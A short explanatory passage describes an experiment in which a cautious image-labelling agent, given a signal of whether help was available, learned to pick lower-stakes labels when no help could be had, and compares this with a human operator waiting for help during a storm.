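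An agent therefore needs something sensible to do when nobody answers. Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested this by giving their agent a signal that showed whether help was available. Asking for help brought a small reward if it was available and a heavy penalty if it wasn't. Labels with higher numbers brought larger rewards when right and larger penalties when wrong. When the images were unfamiliar and no help was available, the cautious versions of the agent never asked for help and chose labels with lower stakes instead. They had learned this from a signal that was always accurate, whereas an operator who calls an engineer during a storm may not know whether anyone will answer, and has to decide how long to wait while the lake is rising.
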